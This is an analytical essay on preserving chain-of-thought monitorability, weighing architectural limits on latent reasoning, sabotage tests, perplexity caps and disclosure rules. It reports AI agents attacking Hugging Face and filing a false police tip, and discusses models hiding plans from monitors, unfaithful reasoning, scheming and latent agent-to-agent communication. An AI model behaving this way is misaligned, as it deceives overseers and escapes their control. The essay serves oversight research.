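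Readers can find things in written reasoning without knowing beforehand what to look for. Korbak and colleagues note that it can give an early sign of a model's goals even if the model has not acted on them. Developers can also search stored reasoning again when a new concern arises, whereas an old test score covers only what its designers decided to measure. After about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt used the agents' transcripts and written reasoning to reconstruct how and why the agents had coordinated (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

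*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people can't monitor undermines accountability. It cites incidents at several companies, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department. A court or regulator investigating such a case would want to know whether the agent had misunderstood an instruction, followed a bad one or set out to deceive. The agent's actions might look the same in each case, but its written reasoning could help tell them apart.

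This argument is a good reason not to rely on test scores alone, but a less direct reason to ban a design. Readable reasoning helps with unexpected misbehaviour only if it contains the relevant thoughts and someone eventually reads it. Overseers could also learn a lot from a detailed record of an agent's actions, whatever its architecture. The value of an architectural limit is what readable reasoning would add to that record. It would probably add most where motives matter or where a model has planned something it hasn't yet done.

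### Precedent and a common standard

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited its use of looping in GPT-6 Astra so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. But several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. If a leading developer made looping normal, others might copy it and go further, until people could no longer follow any of the reasoning.

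Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn’t go further", others might. He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability, which he said would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Such a standard is broader than a limit on architecture. Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture, and a standard that covered only loops would not address them.

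The two started with some common ground, since both co-wrote the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. TNW (2026) points out that people on both sides of the Astra dispute had worked on it together. Yet the paper recommended only that developers consider whether to go ahead with an architecture that people couldn't monitor, and that they document the decision if they released the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the reports were true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. That was too strong, since no company had agreed on where the line was, which is the gap Kokotajlo's proposal addresses.

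*What is neuralese?*, an essay written the day after the first report about Astra, argues that without a clear line, small and defensible changes towards silent reasoning may add up to the loss of the safeguard. The essay notes that outsiders have no direct evidence of how many steps Astra takes before it writes anything, and that the number may be a setting OpenAI could raise. It also answers the objection that reading the chain of thought would eventually stop working anyway, pointing out that nobody hiring for a sensitive job would give up interviews because brain scans might one day reveal a candidate's intentions.

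There is some evidence against the prediction that developers will keep adding loops. He et al. found that the gains from looping shrink quickly, which would give developers a reason to stop at two or three loops even without a rule. But they also proposed remedies, and that reason will weaken if the remedies work on large models. Supporters of a limit would prefer to set it while developers still use few loops and have little to give up.

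### Forms a limit could take

The easiest option is a joint statement by developers that they will not build models that reason at length without text. Signatories can make the statement as broad as they like, so it could easily cover latent memory and latent communication, in which agents exchange internal numbers instead of words. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns about both latent communication and recurrence in a proposal mainly about disclosure. But a broad statement would leave each company to decide what it had promised, and breaking it would damage only the company's reputation. A joint statement would suit the first column of the table.

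A voluntary cap would be more precise. Developers would agree on the maximum number of steps a model may take without producing readable text. A joint agreement between competitors to restrict their products may raise antitrust problems, so they might prefer to make separate but matching commitments. In California, the state could enforce the cap against a large developer that wrote it into its published safety framework.

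A cap that counted only the steps in one model's forward pass would miss both latent memory and latent communication. Suppose two models each stay within a cap of 100 steps, but each feeds its final internal state into the first layers of the other. After 50 turns, the chain of reasoning can be 5,000 steps long, with none of it passing through text. A single model could do much the same by saving its final state and loading it into its first layers later. To prevent this, the cap would have to count every step between one piece of readable text and the next, across all the models and stored states involved. Even then, two agents could exchange internal numbers that people cannot read, without adding any steps to the chain, so communication would need a separate rule.

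A domestic law could apply to companies that refused to sign any agreement, and to businesses that build systems out of other companies' models. A business with access to a model's internal numbers, as with any open-weight model, can set up latent communication between agents after the developer has released the model, and a rule addressed only to developers would not stop that. If the law also limited memory, it would need to exempt the keys and values that ordinary transformers store. A government could also start by buying only systems whose reasoning and messages its staff could read.

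The table also shows the limits of national law. If A's government required readable reasoning and B's did not, a tax of 8 would leave A 5 points worse off and B 3 points better off. A treaty would remove B's advantage. Delaney and colleagues list international agreements as an option and sketch how to verify compliance. Governments would probably agree most easily on the architecture of the largest new models, since few companies can train them. Latent memory and communication would be harder to include, because thousands of businesses could add them later, inside systems that foreign inspectors would not normally see.

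## The case for judging models by tests, whatever their design

Many opponents of an architectural limit share its supporters' fear that models will become able to hide serious misbehaviour, but they object to the method. Some would test whether a model can get past its developer's oversight, whatever the model's architecture. Others doubt that written reasoning was ever a sound basis for oversight and would work on reading models' internal states instead.

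### A limit on undetected sabotage

In 2026, AI safety researchers debated a proposal for developers to agree to use a model internally only if it could not complete serious sabotage without their oversight catching it. Internal use matters because a model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments may have more access and less outside scrutiny than one the public can use. The agreement could start as a joint statement, a call for legislation or a promise to publish results.

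Testers would run a typical monitorability test, with difficult harmful tasks and a monitor about as capable as the model. The test measures what the model can do when it tries, not whether it would choose to sabotage anything. That is harder to measure, since a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested.

Developers already rely on a version of this argument. In their risk reports, they claim that present models could not carry out complicated sabotage without auditors or monitors noticing. That claim depends heavily on models needing to write out such plans and still being poor at controlling what they write. On this view, latent reasoning is dangerous only to the extent that it makes sabotage easier to hide. A developer that believes its interpretability tools can read latent reasoning can prove it in the test, where the monitor may use any technique the developer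 uses in practice.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule limits unnoticed sabotage to 3% of attempts. A developer's current model completes 40% of the harmful tasks and the monitor misses 5% of those, so the model succeeds unnoticed 2% of the time and passes. A new model that carries an internal state from token to token completes 50%, and the monitor, with less text to read, misses 20% of those, so the new model succeeds unnoticed 10% of the time and fails. The developer could then go back to the old design or add a tool that reads internal states. If the tool cut the misses to 5%, the new model would succeed unnoticed 2.5% of the time and the developer could use it.

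An ordinary transformer can fail too. If a later one with the same architecture completed 80% of the tasks and the monitor still missed 5%, the result would be 4%. The rule is therefore partly a cap on capability, but the cap rises as oversight improves, so a developer that fails can always work on improving oversight. Supporters of architectural limits admit that models of any design are likely to do more and more within a single forward pass, and the rule addresses this weakness in their approach.

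Judging models by tests would also avoid the need to define neuralese. Some researchers thought the term was too vague to enforce consistently, though others replied that a limit on serial depth can have a precise mathematical definition.

### Whether the tests would settle anything

One objection is that tests apply to a finished model, which the developer has paid for and wants to use. Supporters of the outcome rule see this timing as an advantage, because they think it is easier to get a new design pulled from the next training run once results show that it damages monitoring than to get it refused on a theory.

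Either side could be right about how people behave inside a company, depending largely on whether a failed test really stops a model. If it does, the developer loses the money it spent on training, so it has good reason to try a risky design on small models first. If everyone expects a failed test to lead to a negotiation, that incentive mostly disappears. A joint statement with no outside enforcement looks more like the second case.

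Supporters of a design limit also point out that tests cover only the misbehaviour somebody thought to test for. The outcome rule has a partial answer, because different kinds of sabotage probably require similar skills, such as planning over many steps while appearing innocent. A model that fails badly at several difficult kinds will probably struggle with others. But the rule treats two methods of oversight as equal if they catch the same share of test cases. A detector that picks out known patterns in a model's internal numbers might match a reader of its chain of thought on every task in the test, yet reveal nothing about a motive that nobody had looked for. A developer could replace the reader with the detector and still pass, while losing a chance to notice such a motive.

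Good results are also weaker evidence than they appear. If testers make 300 independent attempts and the monitor catches every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. That limit is reassuring if the model rarely attempts sabotage, but much less so if it does so often. Some researchers suspect that latent reasoning would make models more likely to scheme, a change that a test of ability would not detect.

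The supporters think the most difficult part of the proposal is deciding how hard testers should push the model. A model may do a task badly at first and much better after practice, so a test that simply asks for sabotage could make the model look safer than it is. In 2026 the supporters expected models to fail the test tasks even after practising them, but doubted that this would stay a fair standard. With enough practice against one monitor, almost any capable model might learn to beat it, and the result would then reflect the practice more than the model the developer meant to use.

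As a compromise, they suggest giving the model about as much practice as ordinary training might have given it by accident. For instance, a developer whose training had put pressure on the content of the chain of thought would have to apply similar pressure in the test. This is sensible in principle, but someone has to estimate how much accidental practice there was, and a developer that estimates low gets an easier test. Critics expect staff to argue about the estimate every time a model fails. An outside evaluator with access to the training records could make it more credible, though probably not much more precise.

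Recent incidents raise doubts about whether the oversight in a test resembles the oversight in the company. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times in testing. The state says the attack on Hugging Face in July lasted more than two days. A monitor that raises an alarm does little good if nobody acts on it for two days. An outcome rule could address this by counting sabotage as caught only if someone stopped it in time. The test would be slower and more expensive, but it would be a much better measure of whether oversight prevents harm.

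### Reading internal states instead of text

At a workshop on chain-of-thought monitoring in July 2026, some participants called for a ban on recurrent architectures, arguing that looping lets a model do more reasoning without writing it out. An interpretability researcher who attended concluded instead that the field should rely less on written reasoning and learn to interpret what happens inside models.

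The argument starts with how chains of thought came about. Researchers introduced them in 2022 as a way of prompting models to do better on hard problems, and OpenAI made them part of training with o1 in September 2024. They happened to be useful for oversight, though nobody designed them for it. If a cheaper or more powerful way of reasoning comes along, developers will probably adopt it. Supporters of a limit share this prediction and use it to argue for a rule, while the researcher took it as a reason to prepare for a time when chains of thought are no longer useful for oversight.

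A second argument is that a model's written reasoning was never a full record of its computation. A model asked whether 51 is prime may settle on "no" while reading the question, before writing anything, and then write that 51 = 3 × 17. The explanation is correct, but the model might have reached its answer by a bad rule, such as that no two-digit number ending in 1 is prime. It would then get 61 wrong, and its written reasoning about 51 would not have revealed the problem. A ban on loops would leave all the unwritten computation of an ordinary transformer in place.

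Supporters of a limit can accept this and still want the limit, because they only need the text to record some part of any plan too long for a single pass. A harder problem for them is that a model may write at length and still give a false account. Experiments have repeatedly found written reasoning that leaves out the true cause of an answer. Participants at the workshop knew these results well but were not very worried, because present models are bad at deceiving people this way on purpose. The researcher found that odd in a group that otherwise expected AI to advance very quickly, and recommended assuming that a chain of thought could be deceptive, even if the developer has trained the model to be honest in it.

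It is less clear what should replace the text. The researcher did not expect reading internal states to be easy, doubted that existing interpretability tools would be enough, and admitted to some discomfort at concluding, as an interpretability specialist, that interpretability was the answer. These doubts weaken the argument as a case against limits, because keeping models dependent on text in the meantime is worth more if the tools might not arrive in time. The argument is stronger as a warning about priorities, since a field that had won a ban on looping might feel safer than it was and spend less on the tools it would eventually need.

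The Hugging Face attack was a small test of monitoring agents by reading their reasoning. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack the day after the workshop, and the researcher bet that the agents' reasoning would contain a detailed record of what they did. The researcher added that the field should radically rethink this kind of monitoring if the record was not there. The later investigation by Wijk and colleagues showed that the reasoning was informative in that case, at least afterwards. That does not establish whether a monitor reading it live would have led anyone to stop the attack.

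### How a neutral measure can steer design

A rule that never mentions design can still change what developers build. OpenAI and Anthropic argued over one such case in late 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed a shared measure of progress in AI. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. Developers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. If a model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Its overall loss is the average over many tokens, and a lower loss means better predictions.

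OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief puts this loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and says that models began to resolve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 50%.

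Pachocki suggests that developers agree on limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). They would not cross the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Like the sabotage rule, the scheme lets capability rise as oversight improves, but it measures capability alone, without a monitor in the test.

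Perplexity is attractive to regulators used to compute thresholds because a model could not avoid a perplexity limit by using a better architecture. A looped model that predicts text as well as a conventional one after less training would get the same score. A staff member at the evaluator METR, speaking personally, made much the same point in a comment collected in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), calling perplexity a better basis than compute because so much progress comes from using compute more efficiently.

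In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but described three drawbacks. One is that the measure ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, explains that a limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

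Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the limit by adjusting training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual training objective was a trick or honest research. With looped models, a developer could also measure the loss at two loops and run the model at ten.

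The third drawback bears most directly on design. Kaplan expects developers who are barred from improving pretraining to put more into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and, according to 凤凰网, has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes another possibility from the same reply, that developers would use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues also worry about those methods, because a developer that had stored them up could leap ahead once the limit was relaxed or broken. They still favour the limit, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates it, because they think a first standard can be amended.

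Estimates of how much a cap would slow progress are uncertain. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the pace. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold, particularly once developers could work only on improvements the cap allowed.

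A cap on perplexity could help or harm oversight. In its study, OpenAI traced two threats to monitorability back to training, one from better pretraining and one from reinforcement learning. The cap would limit the first but might well worsen the second. It would also push developers towards a particular way of making models reason, even though it contained no requirements about reasoning.

Comparing models from different companies is easier. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two equally good models have a total loss of 100 on a passage, one that splits it into 100 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 130 has 0.77. Measuring loss per character on a common text would remove this discrepancy, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a text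 fairly easily.

A sabotage test would also influence developers' choices. As long as reading text is the easiest way to catch sabotage, the test would keep most developers using written reasoning without requiring it. But it would reward developers for tuning their monitors to the kinds of sabotage that testers tend to use. Kaplan's own remedy, as 凤凰网 describes it, is for developers to track loss together with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

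### Combining a design limit with outcome tests

Developers could also promise both not to build models that reason at length without text and not to use any model that could complete serious sabotage unnoticed. The table compares this hybrid with each rule alone.

| Model and test result | Design limit | Outcome rule | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs text for long reasoning; monitor catches sabotage | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
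| Needs text for long reasoning; monitor misses sabotage | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Reasons at length without text; monitor catches sabotage | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Reasons at length without text; monitor misses sabotage | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

The second row gives supporters of a limit on architecture a strong reason to want tests too. A conventional model can become dangerous through scale or training alone, and such a limit would not prevent that.

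The hybrid's drawback appears in the third row, where a developer that had really learned to read latent reasoning still could not use its design. Those who favour the hybrid would accept this because they don't trust a pass in that row very much, given the disputes over how hard to push models in testing and what to test for. Excluding the riskiest designs in advance would lead to fewer narrow failures and fewer disputes over finished models. The design limit would also give interpretability research more time and, if latent reasoning does encourage scheming, make scheming less likely.

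In a softer version, developers would still accept the design limit but would publish their monitorability results instead of promising a given score. An outside body would approve the methods and see the unredacted results. With no pass mark, developers would have less to gain from gaming the tests, and they could include experimental tests that are too unreliable for pass-or-fail decisions. In one such test, a separate team would deliberately train a hidden fault into a model and see whether the developer's auditors found it. However, a developer could publish a terrible result and keep using the model.

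The hybrid's design limit need not be permanent. The Frontier Model Forum prefers written reasoning only until interpretability offers similar insight, and Pachocki's first limit would also end once monitoring reached a milestone. The hybrid's limit could likewise end once tools for reading internal states had passed tests that developers and outside evaluators chose beforehand. They would have to agree on those tests before any developer had a finished model waiting on the result.

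## The case for disclosure before limits

People could argue about limits and tests more usefully if they knew what developers were building, but in September 2026 they mostly had to guess. After the press leak about GPT-6 Astra, Pachocki promised to share more about its architecture later, according to Kahn. He gave one figure, saying that the depth of its computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". OpenAI had nothing to add when Hashim asked for more detail.

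The figure settles little, because outsiders don't know GPT-4's depth either. It may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* equates doubling depth through looping with years of ordinary growth in transformers. The paper also says the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, though the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a large part of it. Neither side of the argument about looping could therefore say how much harm looping had done in the case that started the argument.

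Advocates of disclosure want companies to publish more evidence about risk before anyone sets a limit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, expects the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced on everyone, but thinks it is too early to write them. Companies describe their safety practices too loosely for an auditor to verify, and there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI. Publishing much more evidence would let companies copy rivals' methods, which is hard to do privately for social and legal reasons. It would also bring in scientists who would suffer from a catastrophe but don't profit from rapid AI development, and it would let readers judge whether an evaluator had done a good job.

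### Redwood's reporting proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) describes what companies could publish about architecture, mainly a regular report on opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind introduced this measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). Each company would give the approximate depth of the near-frontier models its staff use widely, and the greatest depth among those with more than trivial use. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, perhaps only by interviewing employees and giving whistleblowers a way to contact it.

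"Near-frontier" covers every general-purpose model inside the company that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A December 2026 report would cover any internal model that at least matched the best one the public could use in June. Specialised image generators don't count.

The definition includes research prototypes that the company may never release. Redwood Research wants to learn how monitorability varies with architecture, and a survey of released models would show only the designs that companies chose. It is also easier for a company to drop a bad design early in its research.

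Disclosure would still miss small trials, since it is meant to catch prototypes promising enough for a company to have scaled them up a lot. The headline maximum might also miss a deep prototype that only a few researchers had run, because it leaves out models with trivial use.

Depth is also a poor measure of some forms of latent communication. One agent can pass its stored keys and values to another, which may convey a lot of information while adding only a few steps to the chain. Redwood Research therefore asks companies to say in general terms whether their agents exchange internal numbers, share latent memory or receive parts of each other's stored keys and values.

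Companies could report no-CoT capability, meaning what a model can do without writing a chain of thought, alongside or instead of depth. This figure is most useful when compared with overall capability. Suppose that in past models, a gain of 10 points on a general index came with a gain of 5 points without a chain of thought. A new design that added 4 points overall should then add about 2 without one. If it added 8, the design would probably be moving reasoning out of the text, regardless of how the company described it.

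Redwood Research also wants companies to publish their views on how architecture and training affect monitorability, along with their evidence. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, check that the company had described them accurately, and run their own experiments. They would then report publicly, leaving out trade secrets. The process would repeat about every six months, and possibly also when a new technique produced a near-frontier model with much greater depth.

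The last item is a written policy in which a company would say which designs it thinks could allow much more latent reasoning, what evidence would convince it that such a design was harmless, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. The company would also disclose roughly what share of its research staff and computing power goes into these designs, which would partly make up for the missing small trials.

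A company could satisfy the proposal with a terrible policy. It might announce, for example, that it would accept any loss of readability for a model that cost 10% less to run. But it would have to put that in writing and make any later change public. It would also have to specify how much readability it would give up for lower costs, which the Frontier Model Forum's "all else equal" preference leaves open.

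### The ICML indicators and audit

Depth describes what a design makes possible. Davies and Guest (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, concentrate on how well monitoring works in practice. They presented their paper at a July 2026 workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It recommends that developers give outsiders access to models' chains of thought and report four indicators:

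- Naturalness is how easily a person can follow the text.
- Faithfulness is how well the text matches the computation that produced the answer.
- Detection is the share of harmful behaviour that the monitoring system catches or misses.
- Uplift is how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the model's actions alone.

Uplift is the most direct measure of whether written reasoning is worth protecting, but readers can't interpret it unless the company also publishes the two detection rates behind it. Suppose a monitor catches 60% of harmful acts from actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, an uplift of 25 points. For the next model, the uplift is 2 points. If the two rates are now 60% and 62%, the reasoning has become nearly useless to the monitor, and overseers catch far fewer harmful acts than before. If they are 84% and 86%, the monitor now catches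 nearly as many harmful acts without the reasoning as with it, and overseers are no worse off.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in a November revision of the same paper, explain how they chose the indicators from 21 candidates. They scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how informative it was and whether outsiders could verify it, then consulted about ten researchers. They admit that the middling scores reflect their own judgement.

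For the July audit, Davies and Guest compared the indicators with what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published, mainly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They found that no company had reported every indicator, though every indicator had been reported by at least one company. The November audit, which runs to mid-October 2026, rates all three companies' disclosure as full on uplift and partial on everything else. "Partial" typically means that a company tested only one domain or used only one method, put the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave summaries instead of raw data.

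Some of the clearest gaps concern faithfulness. No single test catches every kind of unfaithful reasoning, so Davies and Bearman ask for a suite of tests, but none of the three companies reports one. Google DeepMind does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety framework reports, although its researchers have studied it elsewhere. The companies also have no common benchmark for detection. They define legibility differently and rely largely on private tests, so outsiders cannot repeat the results or compare models across companies.

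The revision concludes that companies could feasibly report the full set of indicators, because each has already appeared somewhere. The audit doesn't quite support this, since no company earned full marks on any indicator except uplift, and so nobody has yet shown that complete reporting is practical. The audit is better evidence that companies will sometimes publish unwelcome results. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability for Astra, and Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models.

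Astra also exposed a weakness in the July version, since an outsider who saw plenty of readable text might not realise that the model no longer needed it for complex reasoning. Davies and Bearman therefore added architecture to the access requirement. Qualified outsiders would receive the relevant specifications along with the raw text, so they could check whether the model still had to write to do such reasoning.

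The paper leaves the choice of tests to developers, partly so that they can use the best current methods and partly to make the indicators harder to game. But the three companies' results were so hard to compare because the companies used different tests. Depth would be easier to compare, since everyone could calculate it in the same way, but a company could keep the number low while its training methods made the text unreadable.

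### Trade secrets

Companies have good commercial reasons to hide their architectures. Redwood Research concedes that its reports would reveal some intellectual property but argues that the public interest justifies this. Davies and Bearman scored how realistic it was that developers would agree to each disclosure, giving architecture specifications 2 out of 5 and access to raw chains of thought 4. They quote Anthropic as saying it would "generally seek" to share such information with outside evaluators when it was highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that sharing it carried "a high risk of inadvertent leaks".

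Raw reasoning is sensitive too. Rivals could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Kahn notes that hiding part of the reasoning can make a model harder to distil, so a company worried about copying may be drawn to a looped design partly because it hides some of the reasoning.

The best way to answer the secrecy objection is to have companies report depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, calculated by the same method. If the open model has a depth of 10,000 and a company reports a multiple of 1.5, outsiders learn that the company's model can take about 15,000 dependent steps without producing anything readable. They don't learn whether the company added layers or ran some of them twice, or how it kept training stable.

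A disclosed ratio would still reveal a radical change. Redwood Research calculates that no open model with an ordinary chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. A reported ratio of 50 would therefore stand out in a way that 1.5 would not. Pachocki's "factor of two" was nearly this kind of disclosure, which suggests that OpenAI did not consider such a ratio a damaging secret. It would have been far more useful if he had compared the model with one that outsiders could examine.

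Rivals could still learn something valuable from a ratio. A rival that saw a depth of 50 times next to excellent capability scores would learn that latent reasoning works at scale, and might start its own programme. This is a serious risk for anyone who fears that Astra will encourage imitation.

Davies and Bearman would reduce the risk by restricting access to architecture specifications and raw reasoning to groups such as embedded evaluators, governments and accredited researchers. Developers have already shared internal models and raw chains of thought under agreed terms in a METR pilot. The public would then have to trust these groups' conclusions, which Cotra hopes to avoid. But Cotra accepts that some redaction is inevitable, and the published report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods without including the investigators' prompts or code.

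Some people want much more disclosure. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses *Plan A*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. Under the plan, everyone could see almost anything that one AI researcher could see, including architecture designs. If one country disliked what it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree on a ban. Trade secrets in AI research would more or less disappear. Redwood's ratios and policy documents reveal very little by comparison, so the secrecy objection to them is weaker.

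### Whether publicity changes behaviour

As Davies and Bearman acknowledge, a company can report that its models are becoming harder to monitor and carry on. In their example, OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability, drew criticism from the press and Senator Chris Van Hollen, and released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough to preserve monitorability.

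Voluntary reporting may even put candid companies at a disadvantage. A company that tests thoroughly will find more problems than one that barely tests, and readers may think the less thorough company is safer. This is a reason to require the same reports from everyone, as the EU and California already do for other information.

Disclosure is more likely to work through competitors than through shame, because it would show each developer whether the others were still keeping their reasoning readable. In the earlier example of two developers, with a monitorability tax of 5, a developer that cheated gained 2 points a round until its rival noticed, then lost 1 a round. More frequent reports therefore make cheating less tempting. If a round is a month and reports come every six months, a developer that cheats just after one report gains 12 points before the next, then loses them over a year without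 the agreement. With quarterly reports, which Davies and Bearman suggest as one option, it gains 6 and loses them in half a year.

Disclosure rules would not change what either developer did at a tax of 8, but the public would learn what it was losing and legislators would have better evidence for a law.

There are small signs that one company's openness can put pressure on others. A month after OpenAI published its November 2026 study, the blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) called on every frontier developer to publish how perplexity relates to capability without chain-of-thought in its own models, as OpenAI had done. Developers are free to ignore the request, but a reporting norm could plausibly begin this way.

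### Whether the evidence would come in time

Supporters of an early limit worry most that requiring disclosure first would cause delay. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Suppose a company scales up a new design just after one of its six-monthly reports. Outsiders would read about the design half a year later, and reviewers would need a few more months to run experiments before the argument about a limit could begin. The company may by then have trained a successor with the same design.

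Including prototypes shortens this delay, and so does a policy that commits the company in advance to a standard of evidence. Redwood Research points out that a developer can work out a model's depth before training starts, from the architecture, the training plan and the intended way of running it. The reporting proposal covers only models that already exist. If companies also reported the depth of large models they were about to train, the delay could be shorter still, and outsiders could object before the money was spent. Companies would probably resist this broader reporting harder, because it would reveal more about future products.

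According to Davies and Bearman, Shah and Dragan of Google DeepMind would require developers to show that any move away from the chain of thought had not made their models harder to monitor. Inconclusive results would therefore count against a new design, whereas disclosure alone would let a company keep using it. Shah and Dragan also favour preserving transparent architectures through company commitments or possibly regulation.

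## Can an architectural limit be defined and measured?

A rule could ban certain designs or, as Shah and Dragan prefer, require developers to show that a new design is harmless. Either way, someone has to be able to say which designs the rule covers. The names in public use are a poor guide. Read literally, a law against recurrence would ban every language model in use, because each token a model produces becomes part of its next input. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) call this a feedback loop in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. A literal ban on neuralese would be just as broad, and Microsoft's draft has this problem.

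A ban on only loops inside the model would prohibit a 32-layer model that runs twice but allow a 64-layer model that runs once, even though both take the same number of steps per token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an essay on the press reports about Astra, argues that the looped version is no harder to monitor and may be slightly easier.

A list of forbidden designs would soon be out of date. In May 2026, *Latent Recurrent Transformer* (Huang, He and colleagues) described a model that reuses an internal state from the previous token. Wang and colleagues published a similar idea under another name in August, and by November *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) had added feedback from individual parts of each layer. Wang and colleagues' design changes only a line or two of the code that generates text, adds less than 1% to the work per token and, by their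 description, preserves the standard transformer architecture. If a law banned departures from that architecture, a developer could cite this description to argue that the design was allowed.

Limiting the total number of sequential steps would not work either. An ordinary model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens can already take about *L* × *T* steps, and Wang and colleagues point out that their feedback does not change this. The feedback changes how much information survives from one pass to the next, since an internal state returns to the first layer along with the token. A cap on total steps would penalise models for writing out long reasoning, which supporters of a limit want them to do. The cap has to apply to the steps between one readable point and the next.

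### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues make this idea precise using circuit depth, a concept from computational complexity theory. They treat a model's computation as a circuit in which each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers, and passes the result to later gates. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Some points in the circuit have contents that people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought. The opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between two of these readable points that passes through no others.

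Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step of depth. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the first round can add four pairs, the second two pairs and the third the last pair. Adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. A model can therefore do a huge amount of parallel work without becoming much deeper. This makes depth a suitable measure, since the worry is about plans in which each step depends on the one before.

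Many circuits can compute the same function, and the definition uses the depth of the shallowest one, so a developer can't lower a model's measured depth by changing what it calls a layer. However, any function has a very shallow circuit if the circuit can contain a giant table of the right output for every possible input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule this out by allowing only circuits whose size grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of weights in the model.

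Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so they calculate an upper bound instead. Their algorithm starts at a readable point, follows every path through the model's actual operations, and adds up the depth until it reaches another readable point. Their example is a small network with one input, two layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer contributes 2, for a multiplication and an activation function. The second contributes 4, because it also adds four numbers, which takes two rounds. The output contributes 3, for a multiplication and two rounds of addition, so the bound is 9.

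For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives bounds from 4,490 for the smallest, with 1 billion parameters, to 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. The bound for the smallest is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum of 32,768 tokens, the second term is only 8 × 15 = 120, so the depth of an ordinary transformer hardly depends on how much text it processes or generates.

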